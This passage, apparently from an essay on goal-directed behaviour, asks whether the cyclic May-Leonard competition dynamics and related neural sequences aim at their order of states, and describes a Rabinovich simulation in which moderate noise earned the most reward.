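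This description leaves out the order. Exchanging the values of α and β reverses the cycle, so that C displaces A and B displaces C. The system passes through the same three states along almost the same paths in the opposite direction, so the two targets are nearly identical as sets of states. To make the order part of the goal, one has to include the last dominant species in the description of the state, or write a rule such as "after A, the next to dominate is always B".

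Even with such a rule, a system can follow an order without aiming at it, and a push shows the difference. Someone who is jogged while opening a combination lock and misses the second number starts again, because only the whole sequence opens the lock. If a push moves the May-Leonard system from A straight to C, the system continues to A and then B. It does not go back to B first, because nothing in its state records that B was skipped. The states come in order because each leads to the next, and the system never corrects an error in that order.

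In the biological cases, the sequence looks like a means to something else. The rat's states lead to a decision to swallow or reject, and the slug's irregular turns lead it to prey. The locust's pattern is useful because other neurons can use it to distinguish odours.

Rabinovich and colleagues also studied a game in which a player has a fixed time and earns a reward for each state it visits. Coming to rest is therefore a failure, and the best strategy is to leave each saddle by the fastest way out. In their simulations, with 15 saddles and 1,000 runs at each noise level, the player earned the most with a moderate amount of noise. With too little noise it lingered at each saddle, and with too much it left the channel. The runs were most alike at a slightly lower noise level, so the player did not keep most closely to the order at the noise level where it earned the most.
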